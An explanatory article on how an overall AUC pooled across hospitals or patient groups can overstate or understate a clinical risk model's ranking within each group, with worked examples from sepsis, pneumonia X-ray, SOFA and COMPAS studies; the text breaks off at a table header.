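# Why an overall AUC can hide differences between hospitals and patient groups in clinical risk models

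## What an AUC measures and how a multi-site risk model is used

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely an event is. The event might be sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs), death in hospital, or readmission within 30 days of going home. Researchers usually summarise how well such a model works with one number, the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. When the patients come from several hospitals, researchers often compute a single overall AUC for all of them. That figure can look good even when the model ranks patients poorly at one hospital or in one racial or ethnic group.

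Clinical risk models are common in American hospitals. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half the hospitals they surveyed responded. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2023, 92% had models that predict risks for inpatients, and that share held steady the next year. 80% of users ran at least some models from their records software vendor, so a model is often used on patients its developer has never seen.

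### From a score to an alert

In logistic regression, a common traditional design, the model multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …))

The X's are the patient's values and the β's are weights learned from earlier patients. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, work through a model of this type that uses eight such values to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. Machine-learning models replace the formula with something more flexible but still produce a score for each patient.

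The Epic Sepsis Model is an example of a multi-site risk model in daily use. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the second version in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software gave every emergency and hospitalised patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high.

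The threshold is the score at or above which the hospital acts. What staff then do depends on the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sepsis alert can lead to earlier antibiotics and fluids, and how a high score for general deterioration can bring a rapid-response team to the bedside. False alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable transfers to intensive care, and staff learning to ignore the alerts.

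Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Patel and colleagues report results at two thresholds for Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care. At a threshold of 41, sensitivity was 50% and specificity was 91%. At 54, sensitivity fell to 24% and specificity rose to 98%. The AUC was 0.80 in both cases because it does not depend on the threshold chosen.

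Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

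### Counting pairs

The AUC can be calculated by counting. For example, a model scores seven patients. Three are cases, who had the event, and four are controls, who did not. The cases score 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30, and the controls score 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Pairing every case with every control gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the case has the higher score, 0 if the control does, and ½ if they tie.

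| | Control 0.60 | Control 0.30 | Control 0.20 | Control 0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Case 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Case 0.30 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The sum is 9½ out of 12, so the AUC is 0.79. In general:

AUC = (pairs with the case higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of cases × number of controls)

The "curve" in the name is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the share of cases flagged (sensitivity) against the share of controls flagged (1 minus specificity) as the threshold steps down from the highest score to the lowest. At a threshold of 0.50, the model above flags two of the three cases and one of the four controls. When straight lines join the points, the area underneath is again 0.79. The two calculations always agree for yes/no events, which is why the same quantity is also called the AUROC, c-statistic or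 c-index.

An AUC of 1.0 means that every case scored above every control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means that controls tend to score above cases.

The AUC formula does not include the event rate, the share of patients who have the event. Suppose each of the four controls had nine identical copies. There would then be 3 cases among 43 patients, and the event rate would drop from 43% to 7%. The count would be 95 out of 120 pairs, so the AUC would still be 0.79. But the alerts would be much less useful. At a threshold of 0.50, two of the three alerts were correct before, and now only two of twelve would be. Some researchers conclude that AUC is misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUC was only ever meant to measure ranking and does so at any event rate, but they accept that no AUC value is high enough to make a model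 "useful" by itself. Both points seem right, and they matter when event rates differ between hospitals. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, the event rate ranged from 2.2% at one site to 7.1% at another.

The labels commonly given to AUC values, such as "good" for 0.8, are inconsistent. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected published labelling schemes and found that an AUC of 0.65 is "poor" in one and "acceptable" in another, while 0.85 is "excellent" or merely "good". They write that the cut-offs have "no scientific basis" and reflect a liking for round numbers. They also extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below. Their explanation is that some researchers rework an analysis until the AUC passes one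 of these thresholds. The pattern doesn't identify the papers where this happened. Journals that prefer impressive results could produce some of it, although it also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for impact.

### Discrimination and calibration

The AUC measures only discrimination, which is how well the model ranks cases above controls. Calibration is a separate property, the match between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model gives a thousand patients a risk of 10%, about a hundred of them should have the event. As Riley and colleagues point out, we can observe whether a person had the event but not what their risk was, so calibration has to be checked across many patients.

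The seven patients show that a model can rank patients well but predict the wrong number of events, or the reverse. Their predicted risks add up to 2.8, close to the three events that occurred. If every risk is halved, the cases have 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and the controls have 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. All 12 pairs compare the same way as before, so the AUC is still 0.79. But the predictions now add up to 1.4 events, less than half the true number, and a hospital with a threshold of 0.50, which used to flag three patients, flags nobody. If all seven patients instead have the same risk of 43%, the average prediction matches the observed event rate, but every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5.

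A related problem shows up in real scores. To compare sites on an equal footing, Wong and colleagues looked up the sepsis score that would catch 60% of cases at each one. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 25 would have been well above the line in Michigan and well below it in Atlanta. (Each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, so the four versions were not quite identical.)

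### Sites, test data and cross-validation

A site is a hospital or health system that contributes patients to the data. One site can include several hospitals. Emory, for example, counted as a single site in the sepsis study but combined six. Researchers pool sites partly to get enough cases. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, supplied 103,818 hospital visits to that study, but only 1,850 involved sepsis. Researchers also pool sites because a model developed in one place may depend on local habits of testing or treatment, and they have some chance of noticing this if they have data from several places.

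Developers fit a model on training data and should evaluate it on test data, which come from patients not used in the fitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show that the AUC can be unreliable when a model is tested on its training data. They drew repeated samples from the records of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. When they tested each model on the same patients used to fit it, small samples produced AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 from the full data.

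Cross-validation avoids this without permanently setting any patients aside. The researcher splits the data into equal parts called folds, usually five or ten, trains a model on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats until each fold has been the test set once. The usual estimate is the average of the resulting AUCs. With data from several sites, each fold can be a whole site or region, so the model is always tested on a place it wasn't trained on. The developers of a British model for deterioration in covid-19 did this with 74,944 patients from nine regions, as Collins and colleagues describe, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. A model's AUC therefore need not vary much between places, but the developers needed a separate AUC for each region to find this out.

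### How patients come to be in a racial or ethnic group

A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic, but records of race and ethnicity are unreliable. Patients may choose a category on an intake form, but the categories differ between clinics, and sometimes a receptionist or clinician chooses for them. The US government revised its standard categories in 1997 and again in 2024, and record systems adopt the changes at different times. People also change how they describe themselves.

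Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million patients to their census answers. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health record for 19.3% of patients overall, but for 17.7% of White patients, 35.2% of Asian patients and 39.1% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Where both sources had an entry, 8.0% disagreed. The health records almost never listed multiracial patients as multiracial. Most of those listed under a single race attended large practices with no multiracial patients on file, which suggests that the forms allowed only one answer. The census is also an imperfect standard, since about 7% of people who appeared in more than one census had a different race or ethnicity the second time.

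Race and ethnicity can also be wrong or missing in hospital records. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared children's records with what their parents reported and found that the recorded race was wrong for as many as one child in five in one system and one in nine in two others. *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records* found that ethnicity was unknown in 14.9% of records from British emergency departments, more often for younger patients and those who spent less time in the department.

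An AUC for a subgroup describes the patients recorded as belonging to it. Patients with no entry are either left out or grouped together as "unknown". Small categories tend to be merged into "other", which in the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues included American Indian, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients, among others. A good or bad AUC for such a mixture is hard to interpret for any one of these groups. Small numbers add to the difficulty, since only seven of the 756 visits in MetroHealth's "other" category involved sepsis.

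Collins and colleagues observe that researchers typically report one AUC for the whole data set, and urge them to look at separate centres and subgroups as well. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 57% said they had checked all or most of their models for bias. If a developer pools the patients from four hospitals and reports an overall AUC of 0.85, many of the pairs behind that number match a case at one hospital with a control at another. A doctor at one of the four may not be able to tell from it how well the model ranks that hospital's patients, or the Black or Asian patients among them.

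## How the overall AUC combines comparisons within and between groups

An overall AUC is calculated from pairs of one case and one control. Pairs from the same hospital are also used to calculate that hospital's within-group AUC. Pairs from different hospitals are used to calculate cross-group AUCs, each of which is the probability that a case from one hospital scores above a control from another. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, named this quantity the xAUC and proposed it as a measure of fairness. Two hospitals have two cross-group AUCs, because the case can come from either one, and the two values can be far apart. Because the overall AUC includes these cross-hospital pairs, it can be higher or lower than the AUC at every hospital.

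### The formula

Kallus and Zhou show that the overall AUC is a weighted sum of all the within-group and cross-group AUCs:

overall AUC = sum over all groups a and b of P(a | case) × P(b | control) × AUC(a, b)

P(a | case) is the share of all cases that come from group a, and P(b | control) is the share of all controls that come from group b. AUC(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen case from group a scores above a randomly chosen control from group b. When a and b are the same group, this is the within-group AUC.

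The formula follows from drawing one case and one control at random from the pooled data. The two draws are independent, so the chance that the case comes from group a and the control from group b is P(a | case) × P(b | control). Given that they do, the chance that the case scores higher is AUC(a, b) by definition. Every pair belongs to exactly one combination of groups, so multiplying these two probabilities and summing over all combinations gives the overall AUC. Ties count as half on both sides of the formula, so it still holds when scores are tied.

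For two groups, the sum has two within-group AUCs and two cross-group AUCs, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out all four terms. If hospitals have equal sizes and event rates, the share of pairs that compare patients from different hospitals rises from three quarters with four hospitals to nine tenths with ten. The groups can also be racial or ethnic subgroups, since the formula only requires that each patient belong to one group.

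### Hospitals with different event rates

Suppose hospital A contributes 300 cases and 700 controls, and hospital B contributes 30 cases and 970 controls. The event rate is 30% at A and 3% at B. The model's AUC is 0.70 at A and 0.60 at B. It also gives A's patients higher scores in general, which is reasonable because they are ten times as likely to have the event. A case from A scores above a control from B 95% of the time, but a case from B scores above a control from A only 19% of the time. (These figures fit normally distributed scores with the same spread everywhere, if the controls at A average about 1.6 standard deviations above the controls at B.)

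| Case from | Control from | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 38% | 70% | 147,000 |
| B | B | 30 × 970 = 29,100 | 5% | 60% | 17,460 |
| A | B | 300 × 970 = 291,000 | 53% | 95% | 276,450 |
| B | A | 30 × 700 = 21,000 | 4% | 19% | 3,990 |
| All | All | 551,100 | 100% | 81% | 444,900 |

The overall AUC is 0.81, well above the AUC at either hospital. In about 57% of the pairs, the two patients come from different hospitals, and the model ranks 90% of those pairs correctly. It ranks only 69% of the pairs within a hospital correctly. A doctor at hospital B who relied on the overall AUC would expect the model to rank about four in five of B's pairs correctly, but it ranks three in five correctly.

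The 19% lowers the overall AUC only slightly because few pairs have a case from B and a control from A. Pairs with a case from A and a control from B outnumber them by about 14 to 1. That ratio equals the odds of the event at A (300/700) divided by the odds at B (30/970), so it depends only on the two event rates, not on how many patients each hospital contributes. The further apart the event rates are, the larger the share of cross-hospital pairs that are easy for any model that scores patients at the high-rate hospital higher.

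A model could do this using only each patient's hospital. Suppose it gives everyone at A a score of 2 and everyone at B a score of 1. It ranks the 291,000 pairs with a case from A and a control from B correctly, and the 21,000 reverse pairs incorrectly. The 239,100 pairs within a hospital are ties, which count as half. Its overall AUC is (291,000 + 119,550) / 551,100 = 0.74. This is higher than the first model's AUC at either hospital, although this model cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

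A tenfold difference in event rates is large. In the sepsis study, the highest and lowest rates were 7.1% and 2.2%, so the ratio of easy to hard cross-hospital pairs is about 3.4 to 1. Suppose two equally large hospitals have those rates, and a model has an AUC of 0.80 at each. Suppose it also scores patients at the hospital with the higher rate one standard deviation higher, which is roughly what a well-calibrated model would do. If the scores are normally distributed, the overall AUC is 0.83. This inflation is modest, but someone comparing two models could easily mistake it for an improvement.

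*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* points out that an overall AUC of exactly 1 forces every within-group and cross-group AUC to be 1 as well. Any lower overall AUC leaves some room for a single hospital to do worse than the overall figure. In the example with 551,100 pairs, an overall AUC of 0.95 would allow 27,555 wrongly ranked pairs. Hospital B has only 29,100 pairs of its own, so nearly all of them could be wrongly ranked. No sensible model would fail in that way, but the overall AUC alone doesn't rule it out.

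### Hospitals with equal event rates but shifted scores

The overall AUC can also understate how well a model ranks patients within each hospital. For example, a model might have an AUC of 0.80 at each of two hospitals with the same number of patients and the same event rate. Its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation among cases and controls, but all scores at the second hospital are shifted up by 1.5 standard deviations. This could happen if the second hospital orders more laboratory tests and the model assigns a higher risk for each test ordered.

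For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the average case and the average control, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. An AUC of 0.80 means that d is 1.19. The shift adds 1.5 to that difference when the case comes from the second hospital and subtracts 1.5 when the control does:

- Case from the second hospital, control from the first: Φ((1.19 + 1.5)/√2) = 0.97
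- Case from the first hospital, control from the second: Φ((1.19 − 1.5)/√2) = 0.41

Each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs, so the overall AUC is (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.97 + 0.41) / 4, or about 0.75. The shift raises one cross-group AUC by 0.17 and lowers the other by 0.39. The increase could not exceed 0.20, because the model already ranked 80% of those pairs correctly. With equal event rates the two cross-group AUCs count equally, so under these assumptions any shift lowers the overall AUC. A very large shift would push one cross-group AUC to 1 and the other to 0, which would reduce the overall AUC to 0.65.

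The shift does not affect the ranking within either hospital, and each could set its own threshold. Michigan and Emory needed very different sepsis score thresholds to catch the same share of cases, which suggests that such shifts occur in practice. A developer who saw only the overall AUC of 0.75 might reject this model for one with an overall AUC of 0.77 and no shift, even though the first model would have served both hospitals better.

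### Groups too small to move the total

The overall AUC can also hide a failure in a small group even when event rates are similar across groups. Suppose 5% of patients are in a minority subgroup with the same event rate as the majority. The model has an AUC of 0.80 in the majority. In the subgroup, cases and controls have the same distribution of scores, centred halfway between the majority's case and control distributions, so the model can't distinguish them and its AUC is 0.50.

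Pairs within the subgroup make up 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the total. Pairs within the majority make up 90.25%, and the remaining 9.5% match a subgroup patient with a majority patient. The model ranks about 66% of those mixed pairs correctly, because a majority case still tends to score above the middle and a majority control below it. The overall AUC is therefore:

0.9025 × 0.80 + 0.095 × 0.66 + 0.0025 × 0.50 = 0.79

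When a model fails completely for a subgroup containing one in twenty patients, the overall AUC falls by about 0.01. Most of that drop comes from mixed pairs, which compare a patient in the subgroup with one outside it. If only the pairs within the subgroup were affected, the drop would be less than 0.001.

Real subgroups can be much smaller. MetroHealth's "other" racial category has seven visits with sepsis and 749 without, which gives 7 × 749 = 5,243 pairs within the category. The whole hospital has 1,850 × 101,968, or about 189 million. The category's pairs are about one in 36,000 of these, so the overall AUC would look the same to three decimal places whether the model ranked all of them correctly or none.

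Computing a separate AUC for the subgroup solves the weighting problem but leaves very few cases to compute it from. *KAISEN* (2026) examines how audits of clinical risk models fail when tried on synthetic data. It lists three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity, all of which give the same printed result: there may be no disparity, the audit may have looked at the wrong features, or the subgroup may have been too small for the test to detect anything.

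### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found the first of these effects on a large scale in real data. They used neural networks to look for signs of pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. This is diagnosis rather than prediction of a future event, but the AUC works the same way.

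The radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on images that they had kept out of training. The AUCs were:

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
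| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an overall AUC of 0.931, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Training on both sets of images hardly changed the ranking within either institution. Compared with models trained on only one institution's images, the joint model's AUC was 0.003 higher at Mount Sinai and 0.017 lower at NIH.

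In every row, the AUC for the two institutions together is higher than for either one separately. This includes the first two models, which were trained on images from only one of the institutions and so could not have learned that the institutions' pneumonia rates differed. Both models evidently still gave Mount Sinai's patients higher scores, perhaps because many of those patients were sicker.

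Zech and colleagues added a deliberately trivial model that ignored the images and ranked every patient by the pneumonia rate at their institution. Its AUC on the combined test set was 0.861 (95% confidence interval 0.855 to 0.866). The model trained at Mount Sinai, which used the images, scored 0.862.

The published counts for the full data give nearly the same result. Mount Sinai had 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91.5% of the cases but only 20.1% of the controls. Multiplying these shares gives:

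- Mount Sinai case, NIH control: 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, all ranked correctly
- NIH case, Mount Sinai control: 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% of pairs, all ranked wrongly
- Both from the same institution: the remaining 25.2% of pairs, all tied

The AUC is 0.731 + 0.252/2 = 0.857. This differs slightly from 0.861 because Zech and colleagues used only the test images, about a fifth of the total.

The pairs within Mount Sinai (18.4% of the total) and within NIH (6.8%) contribute about 0.20 of the 0.931 AUC. The other 0.73 has to come from the pairs that cross between the institutions, which are 74.8% of the total, so the joint model must have ranked about 98% of those correctly. The easy cross-institution pairs outnumber the hard ones by 43 to 1, compared with 3.4 to 1 between the sepsis sites. Because the study is an extreme case, it illustrates the arithmetic but is not a guide to the usual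 size of the effect.

The difference in pneumonia rates may partly reflect how the images were labelled, as well as how sick the patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. But the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports also counted an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. If one hospital's images are labelled positive more readily, a model can raise its overall AUC by recognising which images came from that hospital.

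Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from those of its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. One hospital's AUC is therefore also an overall AUC across its departments, and the same formula applies to it.

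### Whether the model got worse at a new hospital

The formula suggests that the joint model's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because the 0.931 includes comparisons between institutions and the 0.815 does not. Zech and colleagues present the fall as a failure to generalise, but 0.815 is slightly higher than the model's AUC within Mount Sinai and clearly higher than its AUC within NIH. It is also the highest of the three models' AUCs in Indiana, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

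A second experiment gives better evidence that pooling can damage a model. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. They kept the total pneumonia rate at 5%, varied only how the cases were divided between the two institutions, and trained a network on each set. The last column below, which is not in their paper, shows the formula's result for a model that ranks patients by institution alone.

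| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both together | AUC, Indiana | Expected AUC from institution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |

When the rates were equal, the AUC was almost the same on the pooled images and in Indiana. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the pooled AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell. All the Indiana figures come from the same patients at one site, so a change in the mix of within-site and between-site comparisons cannot explain the decline. The most likely explanation is that the networks learned to recognise the institution when doing so helped prediction, and learned less about lungs. The inflation of the pooled AUC is clear, but the size of the decline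 in Indiana is uncertain because, with 39 cases, the intervals are wide and overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for equal rates, 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest AUC).

Later work has found related problems in choosing between models. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6% to 75% of the data in a new setting. That wide range suggests that the problem depends heavily on the setting.

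### Why the overall AUC is not an average

Most people would expect a measure's value for all patients to lie between its values for the groups. Statisticians discuss this as collapsibility, mainly for measures of how a treatment or exposure affects an outcome. *Regression and Causality* (2020) defines a measure as strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every group and keeps that value when the groups are merged.

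The odds ratio is the standard example of a measure that does not collapse, meaning that it can be the same in every group but different in the merged data. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 50% to 80% in one group and from 20% to 50% in another group of the same size. The odds ratio is 4 in both. In the merged data, recovery rises from 35% to 65% and the odds ratio is 3.4, even though treatment was equally common in both groups. The difference in recovery rates does collapse, and here it is 30 percentage points in each group and in the merged data.

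Even when every group has the same AUC, the overall AUC can likewise differ from it. In the example with shifted scores, the AUC was 0.80 at both hospitals but 0.75 overall. A looser and more useful requirement is that the overall AUC be a weighted average of the group AUCs, but it need not meet that either. An overall AUC of 0.81 can't be a weighted average of group AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, because it is higher than both.

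An AUC is calculated from pairs of patients. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that it cannot be calculated for one person. Other measures start with a number for each patient. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a case and 0 for a control. Every patient belongs to one group, so the overall Brier score is the average of the group scores, weighted by group size. An overall AUC, however, also includes pairs whose two patients come from different groups, and these pairs don't count toward any group's own AUC.

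Van Calster and colleagues discuss 32 performance measures for models with a yes/no outcome. Whether a measure collapses in the looser sense follows from its definition. For some common ones, with a fixed threshold where one is needed:

| Measure | What it averages over | Can the overall value fall outside the range of the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Patients | No |
| Log loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions) | Patients | No |
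| Accuracy (share classified correctly) | Patients | No |
| Net benefit (true positives minus weighted false positives, per patient) | Patients | No |
| Sensitivity | Cases | No |
| Specificity | Controls | No |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that are correct) | Flagged patients | No |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | Cases and controls separately | Yes |
| Scaled Brier score | Patients, relative to the event rate | Yes |
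| AUC | Case-control pairs | Yes |

Overall sensitivity and specificity are weighted averages of the hospitals' values, but overall balanced accuracy may not be. If, at some threshold, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 30% at hospital A, and the reverse is true at hospital B, balanced accuracy is 60% at each. But A has most of the cases and B most of the controls, so overall sensitivity is 85%, overall specificity is 65% and balanced accuracy is 75%. The scaled Brier score compares a model with one that gives every patient the average event rate. A model that predicts 30% for everyone at A and 3% for everyone at B, which are the hospitals' own event rates, therefore scores 0 at both. In the merged data the average rate is 16.5%, and the same model scores 0.13.

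A measure that collapses to a weighted average of its group values can still hide poor performance in a small group, and comparing its values between groups can also mislead. The model that predicts 30% at A and 3% at B has a Brier score of 0.21 at A and 0.03 at B. Lower scores are better, so the model appears to perform much better at B, but only because events are rare there.

Kallus and Zhou also write the overall AUC as a true average. They compare each group's cases with everybody's controls, rather than only that group's own, and weight the results by each group's share of the cases. In the two-hospital example, A's cases score above a random control from the pooled data 85% of the time and B's cases only 43% of the time. Since A has 300 of the 330 cases, the average is 0.81. A case at B is therefore more likely than not to rank below a random control from the pooled data, which the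 AUC of 0.60 inside B does not reveal. Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, criticise fairness measures that leave out such cross-group comparisons. Averaging the two hospitals' own AUCs leaves them out and gives 0.65, which, unlike the overall 0.81, lies between 0.60 and 0.70.

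## The case for comparing patients across the whole population

Within-group AUCs leave out cross-group pairs, which some researchers think are too important to omit. A clinic might offer a drug to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, or a nurse might have time to call only the 200 patients with the highest scores. In both cases, a Black patient's chance of getting the drug or the call depends on how the model scores that patient relative to all patients, not just other Black patients.

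### One threshold or one pool of beds

Suppose a health plan covers two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each will have the event. The model's AUC is 0.80 in both groups, but it scores everyone in the second group 1.5 standard deviations higher, as in the earlier example of two hospitals. The plan's nurses can call 200 people. If they call the people with the highest scores, about 187 calls go to the second group, and the nurses reach 55 of that group's cases but only 9 of the first group's. Without the shift, each group would get about 100 calls and the nurses would reach 38 cases in each, 12 more in total. The AUC within each group is 0.80 either way, so the plan could not use it to choose the model without the shift.

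Wang, Hong and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation in medicine, because doctors usually apply the same treatment threshold to everyone. Kallus and Zhou add that a hospital may be unable to set a separate threshold for each group where the law restricts treating people differently by race or sex.

Rationed intensive care is the clearest example of a shared pool. American states have plans, called crisis standards of care, to decide who gets a ventilator or an intensive care bed when there are too few. Most use the SOFA score, which gives up to 24 points for failure in six organ systems. Patients with low scores get priority because they are more likely to survive. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested the score on critically ill adults at 22 Midwestern hospitals during the covid-19 pandemic. They used an AUC across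 all patients because clinicians in a crisis would rank each patient against others who arrived at about the same time. At the ten hospitals in the validation set, SOFA alone had an AUC of 0.54, and adding age raised it to 0.62.

Much of that gain probably comes from pairs of patients with very different ages. Patients under 40 had a higher average SOFA score than patients over 80 (6.25 against 5.30), but 5% of the younger patients died, compared with 31% of the older ones. An AUC computed within narrow age bands would show almost none of this gain, because adding age hardly changes the ranking of two patients of similar age.

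The same kind of misranking can affect racial groups. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, examined 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and White patients at 118 hospitals. The two groups had nearly the same distribution of SOFA scores. But in the top priority tier of Pennsylvania's system (scores below 6), 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. One possible reason is that the score uses blood creatinine to measure kidney function, and creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same kidney function.

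Miller and colleagues had to raise the cut-offs for Black patients by two points to equalise the odds of death between the groups, after allowing for differences between hospitals. By that standard, Pennsylvania's rules would wrongly deny top priority in 15.6% of Black patients' stays during a severe shortage, according to a projection from 2014 and 2015 records. AUCs calculated within each group showed little sign of this problem. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* used the same database and found SOFA AUCs between 0.767 and 0.787 in every ethnic group except Asian patients, for whom the AUC was considerably lower.

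### One test instead of many

The overall AUC can also be estimated more precisely than a subgroup's, because it uses all the data. MetroHealth's 1,850 sepsis visits are enough to estimate an AUC of about 0.80 to within about 0.01. For the seven sepsis visits in its "other" racial category, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.20.

Splitting the data also increases the number of comparisons. In *Towards Fair Predictions*, Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) count 16 within-group and cross-group figures for four groups, and 72 possible differences between those figures. If none of the differences were real and an analyst tested each one at the usual 5% level, three or four would look significant on average. A developer can avoid this problem by naming the overall AUC in advance as the single test.

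This is a good reason to use the overall AUC to decide whether a model works at all, but a weaker reason to rely on it for a small group, because the precision comes almost entirely from other patients.

### The cross-group AUC and its disparity

People who want to keep the cross-group pairs don't have to bury them in one total. Kallus and Zhou report them separately, and define the disparity between groups a and b as the difference between the two directions:

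disparity = AUC(a, b) − AUC(b, a)

Their main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and White defendants. The developer replied, among other things, that the AUC was similar in both groups. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on 6,167 people's records from the COMPAS data, with higher scores for people less likely to reoffend. The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black people and 0.701 for White people, so the model seemed to work slightly better for Black people.

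The cross-group figures were much further apart. In 81.3% of pairs, a White person who did not reoffend scored above a Black person who did. A Black person who did not reoffend scored above a White person who did in only 60.4% of pairs. The standard errors were about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

Medical examples vary more. Kallus and Zhou also predicted heart disease over ten years in the Framingham study, which has long followed residents of a Massachusetts town. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues predicted stroke in three pooled studies and tested PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for the risk of cardiovascular disease, on about 20,000 patients. They report concordance indices, which extend the AUC to events that happen at different times. The index is the probability that the patient who has the event sooner got the higher score.

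| Prediction | First and second group | Within first | Within second | First correctly above second | Second correctly above first |
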